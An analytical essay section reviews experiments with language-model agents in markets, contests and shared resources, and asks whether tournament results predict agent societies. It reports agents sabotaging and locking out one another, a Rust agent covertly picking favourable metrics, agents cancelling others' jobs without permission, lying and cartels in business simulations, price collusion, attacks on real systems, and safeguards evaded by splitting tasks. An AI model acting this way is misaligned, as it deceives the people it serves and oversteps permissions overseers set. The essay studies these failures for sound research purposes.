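Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The 14 unseen scenarios had new settings and new background players. The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest and 1 the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario, and the average was 0.43. The agents averaged close to 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most, and only five clearly beat the organisers' baseline program. The theoretical maximum may sometimes have required more cooperation than the partners would give, so the agents may have achieved more than 43% of the gains within their reach.

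Before the contest, the organisers labelled each environment with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents with that weakness would struggle to enforce rules among themselves the way the punishing agents in DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments did.

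With only five environments, though, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a missing skill or a difficult setting. The coordination label applied only to the pub environment, and the label for following conventions applied only to the reality show. Every environment except haggling had the persuasion label. Agents may have scored poorly in the pub scenarios because they coordinate badly, or because something else about choosing pubs was difficult.

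Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the unseen ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that these entrants had fitted their programs too closely to the scenarios they could practise on. But some unseen scenarios included partners who would not cooperate, which probably made those scenarios harder for any agent. The baseline program could help separate the two explanations, because nobody had tuned it to the public scenarios. If its score fell just as much, the unseen scenarios were simply harder.

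Gemma 2 9B dates from 2024 and sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer, so the average score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between practised and unseen scenarios may be a better guide, since it could come from the entrants' code as much as from the model. Running the same 25 programs on a current model would show how much of the gap remains.

### Markets with real goods

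In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents had to learn their goals from people, whereas Concordia's organisers had set each agent's goals. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put their belongings up for sale. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software without consulting anyone.

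Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which until they completed a survey about all four. In the real market, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants then met to exchange the goods.

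The same person's agent closed about two more deals when it ran on Opus than on Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, about 13 and 12 percent of the average price of $20.05. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Similarly, in the haggling test with five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro took a larger share of the gain than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. A stronger model's bargaining advantage therefore seems to hold for real possessions as well as invented listings, although nobody carried out the sales in the mixed markets.

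Instructions seemed to matter much less. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay significantly less either. The MIT competition did find that an agent's instructions affected its results, but it included 180,000 negotiations, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

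Anthropic's later Project Swap provides better evidence on this point. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books on an open trading floor. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

People often failed to notice when their agent did worse. In Project Deal, 28 participants had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. Participants also rated both models' deals as almost equally fair. Replicator dynamics can represent users who switch to whichever model does best, but people are unlikely to switch if they can't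 tell which model that is.

Anthropic found that the market in Project Swap fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, rather than because of their trading skill. Each participant talked to Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's own ranking of the books agreed with the person's on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right.

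Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for a trade. Two agents might swap books only if each judges that its user would prefer the other book. If each judgment has a 61 percent chance of being right, both users gain in only 37 percent of swaps and both lose in 15 percent, however well the agents bargain.

A similar problem arose in Project Deal, where one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Such failures rarely show up in contests, because the organiser usually gives each agent its payoffs in the prompt.

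### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In both markets, an agent that disliked an offer could look for another. Anthropic also tested agents whose tasks could not all succeed. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies worked from separate machines and could all change a fourth, where the program ran. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed the agents for four hours.

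With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, blocked each other's access and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All three agreed to stand down or to settle the dispute another way |
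| No settlement | The conflict was still going on when the episode ended |

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of episodes. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were among the dozens that never settled.

The 98 percent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes, one of its agents locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster. To judge whether a model is safe to use alongside others, a company would also need to know how much damage the agents did before they reached a truce.

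Agents that reached a truce usually did so after realising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their harmful programs, left written apologies and asked for a person to step in. Since only the users or their employer could decide which language to use, asking a person was probably the best move from the start. But all three agents in an episode ran on the same model, which may have helped them understand one another. Agents from different companies might take longer to reach a truce, or never reach one.

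In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute by holding a tournament of their own. They rewrote the program in each language, measured each version's performance, and agreed that the winner would keep control. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents assigned to Go and TypeScript gave up their tasks without outside enforcement.

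The tournament ended the conflict, and the losers kept their word, which selfish agents often failed to do in Diplomacy. But the agents had written the rules, and the one that best understood the measures had an advantage. The users of the other two agents lost their projects in a contest they had not agreed to. They might also have cared about things the contest did not measure, such as which language their colleagues could maintain. If agents settle disputes this way, someone with no stake in the result should choose the measures.

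### One agent per user or one for everybody

Users' requests compete for limited resources, such as computing time, more often than they directly contradict each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether such groups would do better with a single agent. In one arrangement, a coordinator received every user's request. In the other two, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another in only one of them. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models. The table shows results for two Claude models in three of the environments, as a percentage of the best possible result.

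| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a queue for testing and merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

All the separate agents in the table could exchange messages. When agents shared the computing budget but could not exchange messages, they did far worse still, reaching 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

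Like the mediators in *CoopEval*, the coordinator acted for everybody. Those mediators had a fixed plan, whereas the coordinator had to work out whose request should come first.

#### Why the separate agents did worse

In the budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers each had a list of jobs to run overnight. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), but the budget was 100 million. Each researcher's agent knew only how important that researcher's jobs were. Standard theory suggests that selfish agents would take as much of the budget as possible. Some tokens did go to jobs that agents never finished, and groups that wasted more tokens this way scored lower.

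But many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. The agents were not told to maximise their own payoff, which may be one reason they held back more than selfish players would.

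Other agents were too forceful. The OpenAI and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Groups usually scored higher in runs where this happened, perhaps because it freed tokens for more valuable jobs. A contest that ranked models only by the group's total would therefore reward behavior that many users would object to.

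The clinic's calendar was already full, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving somebody's routine appointment and finding that person a new time. The agents were often too reluctant to do this. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving anyone. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care.

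Missing information also contributed to failures. In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents succeeded in 57 percent of these scenarios, compared with 93 percent for its coordinator. When one call contained all the facts, the separate agents succeeded 93 percent of the time and the coordinator 97 percent. But Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message each other, succeeding 81 percent of the time compared with 70 percent when they could. Without messages, they could still share information through the patients' notes.

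In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The ordering agent nearly always had a message about the request waiting for it, but received it in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents also made unfounded claims about people. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models in those teams, identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

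#### Repairs that fit the failure

The most effective repairs differed between environments. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own to lead the others. When the researchers instructed it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight users did better than they had with the coordinator. In the code queue, telling Opus 5's agents the release manager's order of priority worked about as well as adding a leader.

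At the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent when the agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Its coordinator reached 84 percent without these instructions, so the result shows that the agents could do the job, but not whether separate agents would beat a coordinator with the same guidance.

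A leader did not help the personal assistants. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and measured how often the group met the request the second time.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47% | 29% |
| No agent can place the order until it has read its messages | 73% | 62% |

The first row shows that simply trying again worked about as well as the leader. Without that comparison, the leader would seem to have repaired almost half of Opus 5's failures.

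Paliskara and colleagues' design cannot fully separate two possible causes of the gap, divided loyalties and the difficulty of coordinating several agents. A coordinator serves every user, but it is also a single agent with all the information in one place. A group of agents with the same goal might also have stalled or missed messages. Researchers could test this by giving every agent in a group all the users' requests and telling it to serve everyone. If that group did as badly as the original one, divided loyalties would not be the main problem.

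A coordinator also has to see everyone's requests, which rival companies would be unlikely to allow, and groups that form without a designer may have nobody to appoint a leader. The rule about reading messages requires neither a leader nor access to everyone's requests. The platform that takes the order can impose this rule on every agent, whichever company runs the agent and whatever its user wants.

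## Whether tournament results predict societies of frontier agents

Adding a leader helped agents share a computing budget but did not help a group of personal assistants, so even a tested fix can fail in a similar setting. Using tournaments to choose rules for real markets requires a much larger extrapolation. It means inferring that if one rule outperformed another in a tournament, it will also do so in a society of frontier agents, a large population of agents that run on the most capable current models, have tools and memory, and work for different people and companies.

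Economists who test market rules on volunteers make the same kind of inference. The economist Vernon Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, held that laboratory results apply elsewhere "where similar ceteris paribus conditions prevail", that is, when other things are equal. For tournaments of language-model agents, this amounts to six premises:

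- The entrants behave like the agents that people will deploy.
- They pursue the payoff that the organiser scores.
- They cannot act outside the rules.
- The field has a realistic mix of agents, which make their mistakes independently.
- They do not behave differently because they recognise a test.
- The organiser ran the contest often enough.

A tournament based on a false assumption can still rank two rules correctly if the error affects both equally. The same error would make an estimate of how often something happens unreliable.

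### Whether entrants resemble deployed agents

Developers replace their models every few months, so a rule that works only for last year's models is of little use. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how much of a rule's advantage remains when the model changes. Four buyers and four sellers traded in the same market under five sets of rules. In the call market, everyone made a sealed offer, and software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. In two other versions, one side posted take-it-or-leave-it prices. In the bargaining version, software paired buyers and sellers at random, and each named one price. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains from trade that traders realised.

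| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bargaining in pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Five rules make ten pairs. In three of them, all four models did better under the same rule. In each of the other seven, one model did better under the rule that was worse for the other three. Someone who tested two rules on one of these models and then deployed another would pick the better rule 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

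The models agreed in the three comparisons where the average gap was more than 20 percentage points, partly because agreement makes the average gap larger. Chance may also explain some of the reversals, since there were only ten markets for each model and rule. Still, a large gap that appears with every model is a much more reliable guide than a narrow one.

Training can also change how a model behaves in a contest. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic began training it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 still formed cartels in some of Andon Labs' other business simulations, so its good behaviour in one contest did not extend to similar ones. Behaviour also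 varies with the prompt, as *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) notes.

Laboratory economists have faced a similar problem, because their subjects learn. *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*, by Banks, Olson and colleagues, describes early experiments in which people bid for an item that had the same unknown value for everybody. Whoever overestimated the value most tended to win the auction and lose money. Later experiments showed that experienced bidders mostly avoided this, so the first result reflected the bidders' inexperience as much as the auction's design. The remedy was to repeat the experiment with different subjects, which is easier with language models because researchers can rerun the whole contest on each new release.

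### Whether agents pursue the score

Economists usually pay experimental subjects according to their results, on the assumption that people prefer more money to less. Vernon Smith pointed out that subjects may also find the task tiring or care about what others earn. Experimenters therefore make rewards large relative to the effort and tell subjects only their own payoffs. He warned that when subjects merely act as if profits were real, the results depend more on the experimenter, the subjects and the difficulty of the task. In nearly all language-model tournaments, the models also merely act as if profits were real, because they receive no real reward.

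Models have often failed to pursue their scores. In *MemeEconomy*, they kept choosing harmful memes that earned less than harmless ones, and many of the agents that shared a computing budget never acted.

Agents outside contests can be passive too. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports a two-week trial in February 2026 in which 20 researchers probed agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines. The agents rarely used the tools for scheduling their own work. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told an agent to act autonomously.

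But the tournaments are realistic in one respect, because deployed agents also get their goals from text. A company might tell its purchasing agent to save money, much as an organiser tells an entrant to collect points. The premise is therefore most plausible for jobs with a numerical goal, such as pricing stock, and weaker for a personal assistant, whose user leaves most of what they want unsaid.

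Organisers can check whether agents seek payoffs by adding a choice in which one option gives the agent a higher payoff and affects nobody else. If an agent often picks the other option, its play is poor evidence of how payoff-seeking agents respond to a rule.

### Acting outside the rules

Tournament software normally accepts only legal moves, but deployed agents can do things that no payoff table lists. In Shapira and colleagues' trial, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so, with the researcher's approval, it reset its whole email client and lost access to its mail. The researchers did not follow the agent software's security recommendations, so such failures may be rarer in careful deployments.

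Perfect enforcement can also affect which rule wins. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2 points. If the payment goes through with probability *c*, defecting against a cooperator earns an average of 3 − 2*c* points and cooperating earns 2, so cooperating earns more only if *c* is above one half. Outside the tournament, a defector might avoid paying by disputing the breach or moving its money first. Where payments often fail, repetition with the same partner might work better than contracts.

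This premise holds best when a platform controls the action. For example, an agent can't spend more than the bank allows, whatever tools it has. Researchers could test less secure settings by giving agents a way to avoid payment and finding the point at which another rule works better.

### Copies that fail together

Axelrod's tournaments showed how much a strategy's success depends on its opponents, and a rule's success likewise depends on the agents subject to it. In a society of language-model agents, many members may also run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

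Anthropic found that copies of one model often made identical choices even when they had a huge number of options. In one case, 18 of 30 agents building a game picked the same name for a branch of their code, so at least 35 percent of all pairs of agents matched. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had given them a subject.

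In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to work together and each build something impressive. More than half chose a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

An average failure rate does not reveal this danger. Suppose 100 trading agents each have a 5 percent chance of making a disastrous bid on any day. If their mistakes are independent, about five fail on a typical day, and the chance that 20 or more fail together is less than one in a million. If all 100 always make the same choice, the average is still five failures a day, but none fail on most days and all of them fail about once every 20 days.

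Partial similarity matters too. If the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is *r*, the average outcome of *n* agents is about as variable as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 agents provide only as much protection against bad luck as about three independent ones. Adding more copies to a tournament therefore adds little evidence about how a varied population would behave.

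Anthropic expects agents outside its tests to vary more than those in them, since they will have different backgrounds and run on different models, but still to behave more alike than people would. A tournament among copies of one model probably overstates how alike deployed agents will be. Entering one copy of each of six models may understate it if most deployed agents run on only two or three of them. Organisers could enter copies of each model in proportion to how widely people use it.

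### Recognising a test

There is little direct evidence on this premise. Researchers often disguise a game, and doing so changed the strategies that models wrote in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. But an agent that doesn't recognise the game may still recognise that it is in an experiment.

Suppose an agent recognises four out of five tests and never breaks an agreement when it does. If it breaks 10 percent of agreements under rule A and 20 percent under rule B in ordinary use, the tests will show 2 percent and 4 percent. Both figures are far too low, but they still correctly show that the agent breaks fewer agreements under rule A.

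The comparison can fail if one rule makes the test easier to recognise. If rule B involves constant notices about penalties, the agent might recognise 95 percent of the tests of B. It would then break only 1 percent of agreements in tests of B, and B would look safer than A.

Recognising a test may even make an agent behave worse. Anderson describes agents that attacked real systems during security tests. If they thought those systems were part of the exercise, recognising the test made them more dangerous. Organisers can reduce this problem by using real goods, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, or by mixing test cases into an agent's ordinary work.

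### How many runs are enough

If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *q* gives the highest failure rate consistent with zero failures at the 95 percent confidence level.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
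| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A rule that never fails in ten runs could therefore still have a failure rate of about a quarter. Many experiments with groups of agents have used ten runs or fewer, and *Emergence World* ran its mixed town once. A run with thousands of decisions still counts as one run if an early event can shape everything that follows. In the simulated town where agents could report crimes, runs under the same rules differed widely.

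Comparing two rules can take even more runs. If one rule fails 20 percent of the time and another 10 percent, a researcher needs about 200 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. More runs are often affordable with language models, but they reduce only the effect of chance and don't correct for an unrealistic field.

### How laboratory tests fared in the spectrum auctions

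The American spectrum auctions show how well earlier tests of market rules worked in practice. In 1994, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies. Companies could bid on many licences at once, and the auction ended only when a round passed without a new bid. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) describes how economists used experiments to test broad rules, develop the auction software and help manage the first auction.

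In a later auction, in 1996 and 1997, some bidders appeared to send messages through their bids. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, give the example of two companies, US West and McLeod, that both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota. US West outbid McLeod for a different licence, in Waterloo, Iowa, with a bid of $313,378, which ended in Rochester's market number, 378. McLeod had to raise its bid from $287,000 to $345,000 to get Waterloo back. US West later did the same in another market, and McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester. Cramton and Schwartz stress that such evidence is circumstantial and does not prove what the bidders intended.

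Six of the 153 bidders regularly signalled like this, and they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of frequencies, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Prices were not much lower in the markets where they had signalled. Cramton and Schwartz argue that this doesn't show signalling was harmless, because bidders may have signalled where competition was strongest, and the threat of signalling could have lowered prices elsewhere.

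Laboratory tests had already shown this general kind of behaviour. Banks and colleagues note that people made unnecessarily large bids in experiments in the 1980s, and that some volunteers who knew each other seemed to avoid raising each other's bids. Porter and Smith (2006), who examined the strategies bidders used to exploit the FCC's rules in *FCC Spectrum Auction Design*, wrote that these strategies "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments" (quoted in Giberson, *FCC Auction Design*).

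Porter and Vernon Smith's view calls for some caution because they were experimental economists judging their own field in hindsight. After many experiments, it is easy to find one that resembles a later surprise. Knowing that bidders could signal also wasn't enough for the FCC to predict that six of them would win so much. A researcher who picked ten of the 153 bidders at random for a test would have had a 66 percent chance of missing all six.

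Two of the FCC's later rule changes made bidders' actions less visible and limited the bids they could make (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in Fcc Spectrum Auctions*). Banks and colleagues complain that attempts to control strategic bidding led to new forms of it and then to more rules, as in the supply chain game.

Experiments were more useful for comparing rules under stated conditions. Banks and colleagues compared the FCC's auction with one that allowed bids on packages of licences. The package auction did better when licences were worth more together than separately, but it took much longer. A regulator could use this result without knowing exactly how real companies would bid.

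Tests of language models have one advantage over these experiments, in which a student can only stand in for a telephone company, because a test agent can run on the same model that a company will deploy. But findings about people may not apply to agents. Vernon Smith cites experiments in which two or three human sellers of identical goods tended to compete prices down. In Anthropic's similar game, agents with a private channel soon agreed on minimum prices.

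### Sandboxes and their critics

Some researchers want to build test economies before agents spread through the real one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade, and ask how easily trouble can spread between it and the human economy. They expect that, by default, a large agent economy will emerge that is poorly separated from the human one. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading probably helped cause. They suggest that agents for higher-risk sectors might first have to pass tests in a sealed sandbox. Chupilkin similarly wants researchers to vary the rules in every simulation as a standard check.

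Lee and colleagues doubt that present experiments contain agent societies at all. They argue that a valid society needs four properties:

- Each agent has its own objective, which may conflict with the group's.
- Shared rules govern what agents may do.
- The agents make their own decisions.
- A large population interacts over a long period.

They find that each existing system lacks at least one. One simulation had 10,000 agents but gave them cooperative goals, while experiments with competing firms often had only two firms. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, outsiders can't tell how many posts the agents decided to write themselves and how many their users told them to write.

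Group size affects how well agents work together. When Anthropic increased the number of agents building a game from 10 to 80, the agents merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A test with only ten agents would have greatly overstated how well those two models worked together in a larger group.

A small experiment can still be useful for some purposes. When critics called laboratory markets unrealistic, Vernon Smith asked whether the missing feature mattered to the claim under test, and whether any field data showed a difference. An experiment with two agents can show that sellers are able to divide a market without messaging each other, though it can't show whether a rumour would spread through a million buyers.

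Making a simulation look more like a society does not solve the problem either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce a group's overall behaviour and still be a poor tool for designing an intervention. The model may get the right total for the wrong reasons, and the effect of a new rule depends on why the group's members act as they do.

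A sealed sandbox economy is safer to experiment in, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully sealed one would be useless, because its value comes from its links with the human economy. Designers could start with a sealed test and then add real users and money in small amounts, checking at each step whether the rule that did better in the sealed test still does better.

### The recent incidents as a check

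Anderson discusses three real incidents, made public between November 2025 and August 2026, that offer a rough check on these arguments. In one, agents coordinated an attack on another company through a channel nobody had intended them to use. In another, agents contacted one another across test runs that should have been separate. In the third, hackers divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different agents, and so got past safeguards that judged each task alone.

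Anderson points out that researchers had already warned of such failures. The incidents also count against two of the premises. The agents found ways to act that their developers had not intended, and their failures were not independent, since some agents justified continuing an attack by saying that others were doing it.

The incidents are weak evidence about anything else. Nobody knows how many similar deployments ran without trouble, and some details of the first incident are still unclear. They also can't show which rules would have worked better, because nobody ran the same deployment under two sets of rules.

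### Four kinds of forecast

Tournaments are a good way to show that a failure can occur. Shapira and colleagues don't estimate failure rates, because a single example establishes a vulnerability. Such a finding carries over to deployed agents if they have the same opportunity and a similar reason to take it. A tournament without a failure is much weaker evidence that the failure can't happen.

Forecasts of which rule will do better deserve moderate confidence when the gap is large, appears with several models and prompts, and has an explanation that also applies outside the tournament. For example, mediators did well in both *CoopEval* and Ng and Shen's barter market, while contracts did well only in *CoopEval*. A designer could therefore have more confidence in mediators than in contracts, at least where agents trust whoever runs the mediator.

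Tournament results are poor predictors of how often agents will behave a certain way. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about three times as often in one study of the prisoner's dilemma as in another, and there is no reason to expect a third setting to match either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses language models to simulate strategic decisions, limits its claims to patterns rather than exact estimates. A measured rate is useful when a company tests the same model, prompt and task it will deploy, over hundreds of runs, and repeats the test after every update.

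Tournaments provide almost no basis for predicting what a society of agents will become. Even a small group's performance can be hard to predict from how its members perform alone. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, so that the evidence common to all four favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 percent.

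A society would also change in response to its own results, as people copied successful agents and rewrote rules that failed. Researchers could start with a narrower test, running the same market with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents to see whether the same rule does better at each size. If the ranking of the rules keeps changing as the population grows, they would have no grounds for extending it to a million agents.
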